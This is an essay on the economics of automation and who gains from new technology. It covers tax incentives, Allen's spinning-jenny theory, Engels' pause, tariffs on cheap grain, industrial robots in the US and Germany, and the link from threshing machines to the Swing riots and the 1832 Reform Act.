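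There is less direct evidence that tax breaks for machines reduce employment, and some of it suggests the opposite. Zwick cited studies in which the firms and places that gained most from the faster deductions bought more equipment and kept or expanded their workforces. In one study, firms hired skilled workers and shed unskilled ones. Lawrence Katz cited French research in which automation raised employment in industries that faced foreign competition but not in others. A tax on automation could therefore destroy jobs in exporting industries, because their foreign rivals would not pay it.

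Other critics question whether the bias exists. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* argues that American law favours capital when judged against an income tax but penalises it when judged against a consumption tax, and that choosing between these standards is a value judgement. Building a robot also takes the work of engineers, whom the government often taxes more heavily than the workers the robot replaces. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that cashiers who lose their jobs to self-checkout machines can do other useful work. They can, but the studies that Acemoglu and colleagues draw on found that people who lose a job earn 5 to 25% less in the long run.

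### High wages and the spinning jenny

The best-known historical case for the theory is the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation of why Britain industrialised first. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) writes that British wages in the mid-eighteenth century were among the highest in the world, and especially high compared with the cost of equipment. A spinning wheel was cheap but took a lot of labour. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the 1760s, cost much more but let one person spin many threads at once. In 1770 a jenny paid for itself only in England, so Allen thinks it was worth inventing only there. Mechanical spinning then produced so much cheap yarn that demand for handloom weavers grew and their wages rose sharply, and inventors began working on a power loom.

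Engineers kept improving the spinning machines until they reached what Allen calls a tipping point, when the machines saved money even where labour was cheap. Manufacturers on the Continent then bought the most advanced machines. If Allen is right, high wages determined where people invented mechanical spinning, and low wages elsewhere only delayed its spread.

Several historians doubt Allen's wage figures. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected pay records for hand spinners and found that these women and children earned very little. Judy Stephenson found that some of the London building wages in the usual comparisons were what contractors charged, and that the men took home 20 to 30% less. Allen has defended his figures. The evidence on spinners is the more serious problem for him because the jenny replaced spinners, though what matters is their pay relative to the price of a jenny.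 Christine MacLeod found in her study of English patents that few eighteenth-century inventors gave saving labour as their aim. They may have avoided mentioning it because workers sometimes broke labour-saving machines.

The motive is clearer in a later American case. Labourers at ironworks used to wheel ore, coke and limestone across a gantry and tip them into the top of the blast furnace. As unskilled wages rose relative to the cost of machinery, firms replaced these men with containers that ran up a track and emptied themselves. Between 1879 and 1914 the average American blast furnace plant grew from 122 to 183 workers, while its output rose about fifteenfold.

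### Public research and solar panels

Governments can also pay for inventions that private firms would neglect. A firm that discovers a principle of biology cannot charge everyone who later uses it, so firms do too little of this kind of research. Allen gives the example of hybrid maize in the United States. University scientists worked out the biology, and state experiment stations and the Department of Agriculture turned it into a usable crop before companies started selling the seed. Congress had set up the department in 1862 to help settle and develop the West, so its research aimed mostly at making land more valuable and much less at replacing labour.

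Governments subsidised demand for solar panels as well as research into them. Bell Laboratories made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for the next two decades panels were too expensive for much besides satellites. The American government funded research after the oil crisis of 1973, Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of solar power a high price for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers built enormous factories to meet the demand. Panels now cost less than 1% of what they cost in the mid-1970s.

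Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT studied why the cost of solar panels fell between 1980 and 2012. They found that research contributed most over the whole period, that larger factories mattered more after 2001, and that policies which enlarged the market had encouraged both. This is an example of the market size effect, with governments creating much of the demand. Public money probably brought cheap solar power forward by many years, because few people would have bought panels at 1970s prices. Panels might eventually have become cheap without government help, partly because chip makers were also learning to process silicon.

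### Proposals for AI that complements workers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on a thousand years of new technology to argue that wages rise only if the technology makes employers want more workers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gains. They reject the belief that wages automatically rise with output, which they call the productivity bandwagon. In early industrial Britain, neither condition was met for decades, a period Allen named Engels' pause. Acemoglu and Johnson think AI companies now put too much effort into matching human abilities and too little into making machines useful to people, which could mean, for example, helping nurses safely do some of what only doctors do today.

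They and the economist David Autor have proposed equal taxes on employing people and on owning equipment and software, and more public research into tools that complement workers. They also want experts within government to advise on which AI systems public schools and health programmes should buy. Governments pay for a great deal of teaching and medicine, so they could create a market for such tools, much as Germany did for solar panels. "We Must Act Now", the economists' statement of July 2026, has the same goal but does not specify which of these measures to use.

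Any tax or subsidy of this kind requires officials to distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them. Katz pointed out that American tax law can separate buildings from equipment and equipment from software, but that one program may help workers while another displaces them. Zwick expected firms to relabel their purchases. Consultants already help companies pass off fixed parts of new buildings as short-lived equipment to deduct the cost sooner. General-purpose AI makes the distinction harder because the same model can draft a letter for a clerk to check, or write and send it without one.

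### The cleaning tool and the cleaning robot

Barnett and colleagues predict that full automation will beat tools that assist people. To support this, they compare a cleaner who uses a vacuum or a robotic arm with a robot that does the whole job. The tool still requires a person in every room, while a company with robots could clean a thousand rooms at once and employ no cleaners.

Suppose a cleaner costs 20 an hour and cleans one room an hour. A tool that costs 1 per room lets the cleaner do two, so each room now costs 11. To undercut the cleaner, a robot must now clean a room for less than 11 instead of less than 20. If the cost of robots falls by 20% a year, the tool keeps the cleaner competitive for nearly three more years. Better tools would add more time, but if a person has to spend at least ten minutes in each room, the cost can't fall below about 3.3 at the same wage. The cleaner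 could accept lower pay to stay competitive, but the tool was meant to prevent that.

The example supports Barnett and colleagues only if robots can do the whole job and keep getting cheaper. It is weakest where the law requires a human worker or customers want one, as many do for nursing and teaching. It also does not show how soon robots will replace workers, which matters a good deal to people in mid-career.

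Dafoe has a different doubt, about whether anyone knows enough to steer technology. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed differential technological development, which means speeding up beneficial or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In his main example, people could have invented the seatbelt before the car and had it ready when cars spread, but it came decades late. Doing this deliberately requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing where each leads, and Dafoe thinks both tasks are hard. Anyone who reliably knew the next workable step in a technology could build a successful business on it, and finding two such steps is harder still.

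Companies might also have soon developed the favoured technology anyway. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Companies needed something like it to make their products useful, and Dafoe suggests that without the safety researchers it might have arrived about two years later. He still supports such work, but would focus it on problems that companies will not solve in time by themselves.

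Dafoe's objection is weaker against taxing machines and labour equally than against picking particular inventions, because a government can equalise taxes without knowing which machines will be developed.

### When steering lasts

Support for solar power had a lasting effect because panels became cheaper as more people bought them, until they could compete with coal unaided. Low wages, by contrast, deterred other countries from adopting spinning machines only until the machines improved. Support for AI that helps workers could have a similarly lasting effect if those tools keep improving with use and remain cheaper than full automation. The effect is also more likely to last if the support comes early, before full automation gains technological momentum.

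If the machine that replaces a worker keeps getting cheaper regardless of the tax, the tax only delays the replacement. In the earlier example, equal taxes would have saved the worker's job until the machine's cost fell from 119 to 100. That would take almost nine years if the cost fell by 2% a year, but about nine months if it fell by 20% a year. Adding the model's 10% automation tax would give the worker another five months at the faster rate.

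A government could keep raising the tax as machines improved, but the cost to society would rise too. Protecting a worker from a so-so machine costs almost nothing, because the machine would have saved almost nothing. Once a robot can clean a room for 5 and a cleaner with good tools costs 11, each room left to the cleaner costs society an extra 6. It may then be cheaper to let the robot do the work and pay the cleaner part of the savings.

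## Who gains and who loses from the same technology

When a machine does a job more cheaply than a person, the savings may go to the machine's owner, to customers through lower prices, or to the displaced worker if the government taxes part of the savings and passes the money on. Economists have argued longest over who got them in early industrial Britain, where output per worker rose for decades while ordinary people could buy only a little more than before.

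### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The title refers to the earlier period of slow wage growth, which was ending when Friedrich Engels published his book on the English working class in 1845. By then profits had grown from about 20% of national income to over 40%, and labour's share had fallen from about 60% to about half.

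Some historians blame particular events. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, kept it expensive. Allen thinks the pause would have happened anyway, and built a model of the economy to explain why:

1. From about 1800, the new industries were large enough to raise output per worker across the country. The economy then needed much more capital, including machines, factories, and houses for people moving to the towns.
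2. Capital was scarce, and employers could not easily use extra labour in its place. The rate of profit therefore rose from about 10% to over 20%.
3. Owners saved part of their income. Workers, to judge by household budgets from the period, saved nothing on average. Investment therefore rose along with profits.
4. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to grow as fast as output.

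The second step depends on how easily capital and labour can replace each other. Allen estimates that if wages had risen by 10% relative to the cost of capital, employers would have used only about 2% more capital per worker. When substitution is this difficult, a small shortage of capital makes its owners much richer. For example, if land takes a steady 20% of national income while capital starts at 20% and labour at 60%, a capital stock 10% below what the new technology requires raises capital's share to about 27% and lowers labour's to about 53%.

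For the third step, Allen estimated how much of national income owners invested:

investment share = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

Investment is 6.7% of national income when profits and rents are each 20%, and 9.5% when profits are 40% and rents are 12%. Actual investment rose from about 6% in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s.

Allen gave the model the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the changes between those years fairly well. When he ran it without faster technical progress, inequality did not rise, but neither did output per worker. Without population growth, wages almost kept up with output, because the country had fewer new workers to house and equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot have caused the earlier pause in wage growth by itself.

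Allen concluded that wage growth in line with output "was not a viable option", because owners had to become richer before they would save enough. If he is right, the technology largely determined who gained for about half a century. But his argument assumes that only property owners could supply the savings. A government could also have taxed profits and spent the money on housing and sewers. Parliament instead abolished the income tax in 1816 and did not restore it until 1842, so we cannot tell from Britain's history whether public investment would have shortened the pause in wage growth.

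### Two ways to adjust a wage for prices

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, rechecked these numbers using newer estimates of output. He found that Allen's method should have shown output per worker growing by 39%, not 46%. The 12% figure for wage growth came from an older index, and Allen's own index gives 18%. But Crafts's main objection is about which prices to use.

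Dividing wages by the prices of what workers buy gives their standard of living. Dividing wages by the prices of what workers make gives the cost of labour to their employers, measured in goods. Only the second calculation gives labour's share of income:

labour share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Suppose a weaver makes 100 yards of cloth a year, which sells for 1 shilling a yard. The weaver earns 60 shillings and spends it all on bread at 1 shilling a loaf. A better loom then raises output to 140 yards, and competition cuts the price of cloth to three-quarters of a shilling a yard.

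| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth per worker | 100 yards | 140 yards | +40% |
| Value of the cloth | 100 shillings | 105 shillings | +5% |
| Wage | 60 shillings | 63 shillings | +5% |
| Bread the wage can buy | 60 loaves | 63 loaves | +5% |
| Cloth the wage can buy | 60 yards | 84 yards | +40% |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% | None |

The weaver produces 40% more cloth but can buy hardly any more bread. The employer has gained little too, since what remains after wages has also grown by only 5%, from 40 shillings to 42. Most of the gain has gone to people who buy cloth, and in Britain's case many of them were abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by 44%, largely because cotton cloth and other exports had become cheaper.

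The next table gives Crafts's estimates for Britain, with output and wages in 1770 set at 100, and compares his labour shares with Allen's.

| Year | Output per worker | Wages in consumer prices | Wages in product prices | Labour share (Crafts) | Labour share (Allen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% | 56% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59% | 48% |
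| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59% | 49% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% | 44% |

In Crafts's figures, factory owners gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Profits grew from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, while land rents fell from 22% to 9%. Labour's share dipped in the late eighteenth century and then recovered.

Crafts used the right prices for measuring labour's share. Allen could not have done the same in 2009, because annual estimates of output prices came out only in 2015. The correction is a serious problem for Allen's model, in which a falling labour share funds investment. But workers still fell behind, since in 1840 they produced 44% more than in 1770 and could buy only 27% more. The correction may also make the Corn Laws more important than Allen allowed. If workers fell behind because bread stayed expensive while cloth became cheap, the Corn Laws were part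 of the reason, because they kept out foreign grain.

The wage figures are uncertain. Most historians know what labourers earned in a day but not how many days they worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this problem by using the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that earlier estimates were too low for the Industrial Revolution. Their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840, nearly as much as output per worker, while one by the economic historian Gregory Clark rises by 46.5%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either to Allen's, and Allen replies that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth. Kushnarev (2026), in *Labour market concentration since the British industrial revolution*, finds no sustained fall in the labour share after 1750, but relies partly on Humphries and Weisdorf's wages and so is not an independent check.

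### The pause as an argument about AI

Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, disputes the usual story of Engels' pause, which people who worry about AI often cite. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, Atkinson (2025) calls it "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong", and thinks activists use it to slow AI down. He draws on Crafts's work and adds that Britain was also paying off its war debt and suffering bad harvests. He also argues that competition forces firms to pass on their savings, so owners cannot keep them for long.

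The point about competition fits the example of the weaver, and Crafts's labour shares support Atkinson's claim that capitalists did not take most of the gains. But Atkinson also denies that the average worker had to wait fifty years for higher wages, and Crafts's figures are evidence against this. Between 1770 and 1820, wages measured in consumer prices rose only 12%. ITIF (2020) compares that with a 16% rise in output per worker, which makes the gap look small. By 1830, wages had risen 14% and output per worker 25%.

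Wages rose so slowly partly because there was little growth to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. The population was also growing about three times as fast as before 1770. Crafts calculates that population growth on that scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so he regards even a small rise as a good result. A technology that raised productivity quickly could affect wages and profits quite differently, so early industrial Britain is a poor guide to its effects.

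National averages also hide what happened to particular workers. Handloom weavers, whose pay had risen sharply when spinning machines made yarn cheap, earned 276 pence a week in 1805. By 1830 the power loom had cut their pay to 75 pence, the same as in 1770. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (Financial Times, 2026) describes research by Benjamin Schneider showing that hand spinning had once employed nearly one in six women and children. Machines eliminated this work in little more than fifty years, and many of these women found only seasonal farm work or none at all. Threshing machines later took winter work from farm labourers, many of whom rioted. Over the same decades the lower middle class grew from 9% of families to 15%, but the new jobs often went to people other than those who had lost work.

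By 2021 Allen had made these differences central to his account. He had rejected the growth theory behind his earlier model because it did not fit four centuries of evidence. He now argued that the average wage stayed flat because factories competed with hand workers, and some workers gained about as much as others lost. He sees the same pattern since 1973, as services have replaced manufacturing in Britain and America.

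In her Financial Times column, Sarah O'Connor doubts that wage statistics from this period can settle anything about AI. The records are patchy, and Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. That is a reason to look for cases where the same technology reached countries with different laws.

### Cheap grain after 1870

From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought grain from the American plains and Russia to western Europe at ever lower cost. In Britain the price of wheat fell from about 55 shillings a quarter (roughly 218 kilograms) in the early 1870s to less than 23 shillings in 1894. Any country with a port could buy the same grain at about the same price, so comparing how countries responded is close to a natural experiment.

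The economist Charles Kindleberger compared these responses in *Group Behavior and International Trade* (1951), as did the political scientist Peter Gourevitch in *International Trade, Domestic Coalitions, and Liberty* (1977).

| Country | Response | Main gains | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Kept free trade | People who bought bread | Landowners, grain farmers and their labourers |
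| Germany | Taxed imported grain from 1879 and raised the rate in 1885 and 1887 | Grain growers, especially large estates in the east | People who bought bread, and farmers who bought grain for their animals |
| France | Raised grain tariffs from 1885 | Grain growers on large and small farms | People who bought bread |
| Denmark | Let cheap grain in and fed it to cows and pigs | Producers of butter and bacon | Farmers who kept selling grain |

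Germany's tariff on wheat and rye began at 10 marks a tonne and reached 50 marks in 1887, when it added about a third to the price of imported wheat. The tariff also let German growers charge more. A family that ate half a tonne of grain a year paid up to 25 marks extra. Most of that money went to landowners and farmers, because Germany grew most of its own grain.

Gourevitch explained these choices mainly by what each group sold and to whom. Estate owners in eastern Germany favoured free trade while they exported grain, and turned against it when they lost their markets. They allied with steelmakers, who wanted protection from British iron. British manufacturers exported much of what they made and wanted cheap food for their workers. Kindleberger doubted that economic interest alone explained the differences. He also stressed how well the members of each group could act together, and Denmark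 was his best example.

Danish farmers switched from selling grain to selling butter and bacon, much of it to Britain. The cream separator, which came into use around 1880, could quickly process milk from many farms, so a farmer with only a few cows could supply a large modern dairy. Farmers set up the first cooperative dairy in 1882 and had about a thousand by 1900. They shared the cost of the machinery and divided the profits by how much milk each delivered.

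Tariffs explain most of the difference in bread prices between these countries. With free trade, bread in Berlin and Paris would have cost roughly what it cost in London, plus transport. In this case, policy determined who received the savings from cheaper transport.

The differences in living standards are harder to attribute to tariffs. Farming employed only about 15% of British workers in 1871 but around half of those in Germany and France. Nearly all British workers gained from cheap bread, but free trade in Germany would also have reduced demand for farm labour, so German workers as a whole would have gained less. Even in Britain the effect may have been modest. Allen's model, which leaves out foreign grain, still matched the rise in real wages after 1870 reasonably well, though less closely than it matched wages before 1860. He concluded that cheap American food helped workers but was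 not the main reason real wages rose.

Denmark was also a farming country, and its choice of free trade shows that a large farm population did not make tariffs inevitable. But its government deserves only part of the credit for what followed. Farmers organised the cooperatives themselves, and *A Land of Milk and Butter*, by Markus Lampe and Paul Sharp, describes how Danish estates had been improving their dairies for about a century before the grain arrived. Britain, a rich neighbour across the North Sea, also did not tax Danish butter. Danish farmers would have earned much less if Britain had put a tariff on it, or if Germany and France had moved into butter on the same scale.

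### Industrial robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots allow a more precise comparison because economists have studied them in two countries using nearly the same method. The standard definition covers machines that work without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. It excludes looms and lifts, which have only one purpose.

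Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied American commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated how exposed it was from its mix of industries:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry)

If carmakers install 100 new robots for every thousand workers they employ, a town with 20% of its jobs in car factories has an exposure of 20 robots per thousand workers from that industry, while a town with 1% of its jobs there has an exposure of 1.

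An American industry might buy robots because it was already in trouble, which would make the robots look more harmful than they were. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured each industry's robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States. This should capture advances in the technology rather than problems specific to the United States, as long as nothing else was hurting the same industries on both continents. They also checked that the exposed areas had not already been declining between 1970 and 1990, and that the results did not come from the car industry alone. Computers and other kinds of machinery did not have the same negative effects.

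Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's people who had jobs by 0.39 percentage points and reduced wages by 0.77%. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs, including some in shops and construction, because people who lost work or pay spent less. The rest of the country gained from cheaper goods and from the profits. After accounting for these gains, they estimated that the share of people with jobs nationally fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.42%. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of how areas trade with one another.

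Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same approach to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. Social security records also let them follow individual workers from job to job.

| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | Fell | Fell, with displacement about half as strong |
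| Service jobs | Fell in retail and personal services | Rose, especially in services to local businesses |
| Total employment | Fell | No negative effect |

*German Robots*, an earlier version of the German research by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs. But few of the people already working in those factories lost their jobs. Exposure to robots made them more likely to stay at the same plant, where many moved into new and better-paid tasks. Those who had to leave their plant or industry lost a good deal of income and did not easily recover it. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing and started their careers in services.

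German workplace law may explain some of this. Employees in any workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council, which management must consult before dismissing anyone and which has a say in transfers and retraining. These rules give firms good reason to move existing workers into other jobs. Dauth and colleagues did not test works councils directly, but they found that robots displaced workers mainly in areas where unions were weak. Differences between countries in trade or industry cannot explain this pattern, because the comparison is within Germany. But strong unions may be most common at large, profitable firms that could afford to retrain people anyway, so the pattern does not prove that worker representation protected jobs.

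Germany's apprenticeships may also have helped by giving factory workers training broad enough to let them change tasks. The evidence is indirect. Workers moved into more demanding jobs within their plants, but young people in the counties most exposed to robots shifted from vocational training towards university.

Several other differences between the countries could have produced the same results. Germany exports a large share of its cars and machinery, so when robots cut costs, its factories could sell more abroad and buy more from local service firms. Its population was also ageing faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute Europe's early adoption of robots largely to ageing, so some German robots may have filled jobs left by retiring workers. The two studies also cover different years, with the German one ending seven years later.

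A comparison of only two countries cannot show how much of the gap comes from policy. Judging by the results within Germany, institutions probably protected people who already had jobs. There is much less reason to think that institutions created the new service jobs, which kept total employment from falling.

Existing workers in Germany may owe less of their protection to the law than it first appears. In Brynjolfsson's American data on AI, it is also young people's employment that is shrinking, although few American workplaces have anything like a works council. Employers everywhere may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people.

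## How threshing machines contributed to riots and reform in England

English farm labourers in the 1820s had no union and no vote, whereas German factory workers had works councils, and in many places strong unions, when robots arrived. When threshing machines took much of the labourers' winter work, during the decades of Engels' pause, many turned to arson and machine-breaking. The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 were the largest wave of unrest in English history. Parliament passed the Reform Act of 1832 less than two years after the first riots, beginning a long expansion of the right to vote in Britain. Economists have studied nearly every step between the machines and the Act.

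### Threshing as winter work

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand in barns, beating the crop with a flail, when farms had little other work for them. It provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. One landowner near Canterbury counted 23 barns in a parish without machines, where at least 15 men could find threshing work until May.

Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but after about 1810 they became cheaper and more reliable, and farmers began to buy more of them. A worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-powered machine as by hand, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, point out that the machines created no skilled jobs to replace the ones they removed, since horses, women and boys took over from the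 men. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% in places where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment was the same in both.

The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread along the main roads. Labourers burned hayricks, demanded money and higher wages, and sent threatening letters in the name of a mythical Captain Swing. There were more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

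Labourers had other reasons to be angry in 1830. The weather had been bad and the harvest poor, and Irish immigrants were competing for work. Landowners had enclosed much of the common land, so families could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep on it. News of revolutions in France and Belgium may have encouraged some of the rioters.

### How much the machines contributed

Nobody counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or rent with its machine, and others came from manufacturers listing their customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines recorded in Board of Agriculture surveys, then compared the locations of the machines with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes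 with a known machine and in 13.6% of the rest.

This comparison could understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if something else about a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other effect on riots, and chose soil type. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. If machines caused riots, parishes on light soil should have had more riots, and they did.

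By this method, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 extra riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 when Caprettini and Voth simply related riots to machines. The larger estimate looks implausible because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Machines missing from the data probably explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine, the effect of each real machine falls to about 0.7 riots.

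The method fails if soil affected riots other than through the machines. Parishes on heavy and light soil had similar population densities, shares of farm workers and spending on the poor, and similar amounts of unrest before 1830. This makes other effects of soil less likely, but the troubles of 1830 could still have hit wheat-growing parishes especially hard. The machines had also been spreading for twenty years by then, so they help explain where people rioted much better than why they rioted in 1830.

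The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing centres, probably because labourers who lost their threshing could move to a town for work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 such centres, and the link was only a third as strong in the nearer half. The link was stronger than average in districts where landowners had enclosed the most common land, since labourers there had little besides wages to live on. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method did not work well on these smaller groups of parishes and they had to use simple correlations instead.

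Rioting may also have slowed the spread of the machines. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that farmers in the riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards and that people there took out fewer patents. The published article omits these findings, so they deserve less weight than the others.

### Whether poor relief kept the peace

England already had an institution for people who could not find work. Under the Old Poor Law of 1601, every parish had to tax property and use the money to support its own poor, who had a legal right to help. About 11% of the population received relief in 1803, at a cost of 1.7% of national income. In the 1780s England spent 7.5 times as much per person on relief as France did. Sir Frederick Eden, who published a survey of the English poor in 1797, thought labour-saving machines enriched the country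 but threw hard-working people out of their jobs. He wanted parishes to relieve these workers' hardship without holding back the machines.

Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, tested whether relief prevented unrest. They compared the local taxes available for relief in 39 counties, at six dates between 1685 and 1815, with the number of food riots in the years after each date. Up to 1814, counties with unusually generous relief (one standard deviation above the average) had nearly 60% fewer food riots, although the estimate is imprecise. The effect faded around 1800, and between 1816 and 1830 counties that raised more for relief had more riots.

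Greif and Iyigun suggest that the change happened because officials had come to worry more about the cost of relief than about public order, and because relief had begun to encourage population growth, which left more labourers competing for the same work. But parishes also tended to spend more after bad harvests and riots, so a simpler possibility is that high spending in these years was a sign of distress, not a cause of it.

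The study counts food riots, so it provides little direct evidence about machine-breaking. Even in the earlier period, relief did not reduce every kind of protest, and counties with more relief had more disputes over land and enclosure. Parish money could help hungry families buy food, but it did not restore their access to common land or their winter work.

Relief may even have helped the machines to spread. *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (Greif and Iyigun 2013) reports that counties with more relief also produced more patents, and suggests that a safety net made people readier to take risks. The tax that paid for relief could also have encouraged farmers to buy machines. The economic historian George Boyer argued that farmers who hired labourers used the system to pass some of their costs on to neighbours who did not. Suppose a farmer pays threshers £20 a winter and can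 replace them with a machine that costs £15. The parish then gives the threshers £12 in relief, of which the farmer, who pays a tenth of the parish's taxes, contributes £1.20. The farmer is £3.80 better off and the neighbours are £10.80 worse off. As with the American tax rules that favour equipment over workers, a machine could save the farmer money without being worthwhile overall.

### Riots and the election of 1831

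In 1830, at most 3% of the population could vote, and seats in Parliament no longer matched where people in England lived. Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, still elected two members of Parliament (MPs), while Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds elected none. The Whigs, who took office under Earl Grey in November 1830, proposed to move seats from such "rotten boroughs" to the industrial cities and the counties, and to give the vote to more men with property. The Tories opposed them. The reform would roughly double the electorate, but farm labourers would still have no vote.

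It is not obvious why riots by farm labourers should have won votes for shopkeepers. One answer comes from a theory by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. A ruling group that faces a revolt can promise to treat people better, but everyone knows it may break the promise once the crowds have gone home. The right to vote is much harder to take back, so people are more likely to believe in it. The rulers concede when

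cost of reform < probability of revolt × cost of revolt

If landowners expect reform to cost them 5% of their wealth and a revolution to cost them 80%, they should concede once the probability of revolution passes about 6%. This assumes that reform would remove the danger completely. If reform would only reduce the danger, they should concede when it lowers the probability of revolution by more than about 6 percentage points. Reform also has to cost less than putting the revolt down by force.

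Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the theory on the general election of April to June 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. The worst riots took place between this election and the previous one, held in the summer of 1830. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and tested whether reformers (Whigs and a few Radicals) gained more where there had been more riots. The reformers' average share of seats across the constituencies rose by 13.7 percentage points, from 42.9% to 56.6%. Three methods give very different estimates of how much of this rise came from the riots.

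| Method | Effect of riots on reformers' share of seats | Average gain across all constituencies |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for each constituency's political history and economy | 0.47 points for each nearby riot | About 4.5 points |
| Match places that had more than one riot with similar places that had one or none | About 14 points | About 11 points |
| Predict riots from the walking time to Sevenoaks in Kent, where they began | 2.5 points for each nearby riot | About 24 points |

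The third method relies on how the riots spread along the roads. It implies that the reformers would have lost ground without the riots, which is hard to believe. Aidt and Franck conclude that the reformers would not have had a majority without the riots, but this depends on the larger estimates. On the smallest estimate, the reformers would still have won about 52% of English seats.

The evidence that riots had some effect is stronger. Places that later had riots had not already swung towards the reformers in 1830, and riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw near home. Aidt and Franck think voters feared that radical politicians would join forces with the rioters, and hoped that limited reform would satisfy the middle-class people who might otherwise lead a revolution. Voting records cannot confirm that motive, since someone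 who saw a riot might instead have supported reform because they concluded that the country was badly governed.

### Other explanations of the Reform Act

Reform could have failed at several points, including the election. In March 1831 the bill had survived in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. The House of Lords rejected a later version that autumn, and gave way in 1832 only after further unrest in the cities and after the king promised to create new lords if necessary.

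Organised public support seems to have mattered more than fear of revolution when MPs voted on the reform bill in March 1831, although Grey had told the Lords that the purpose of reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared the votes of 466 English MPs with events in the places they represented. For every 10,000 people who attended peaceful meetings and demonstrations for reform in an MP's county, the MP was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Petitions for reform also increased support, but rural riots had no effect. Violence in towns appeared to win votes, but the effect was no longer clear once they accounted for petitions and peaceful campaigning.

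These results are compatible with those for the election. Many MPs spent the winter in London and saw none of the unrest, while voters in small market towns lived among the farms where the riots took place.

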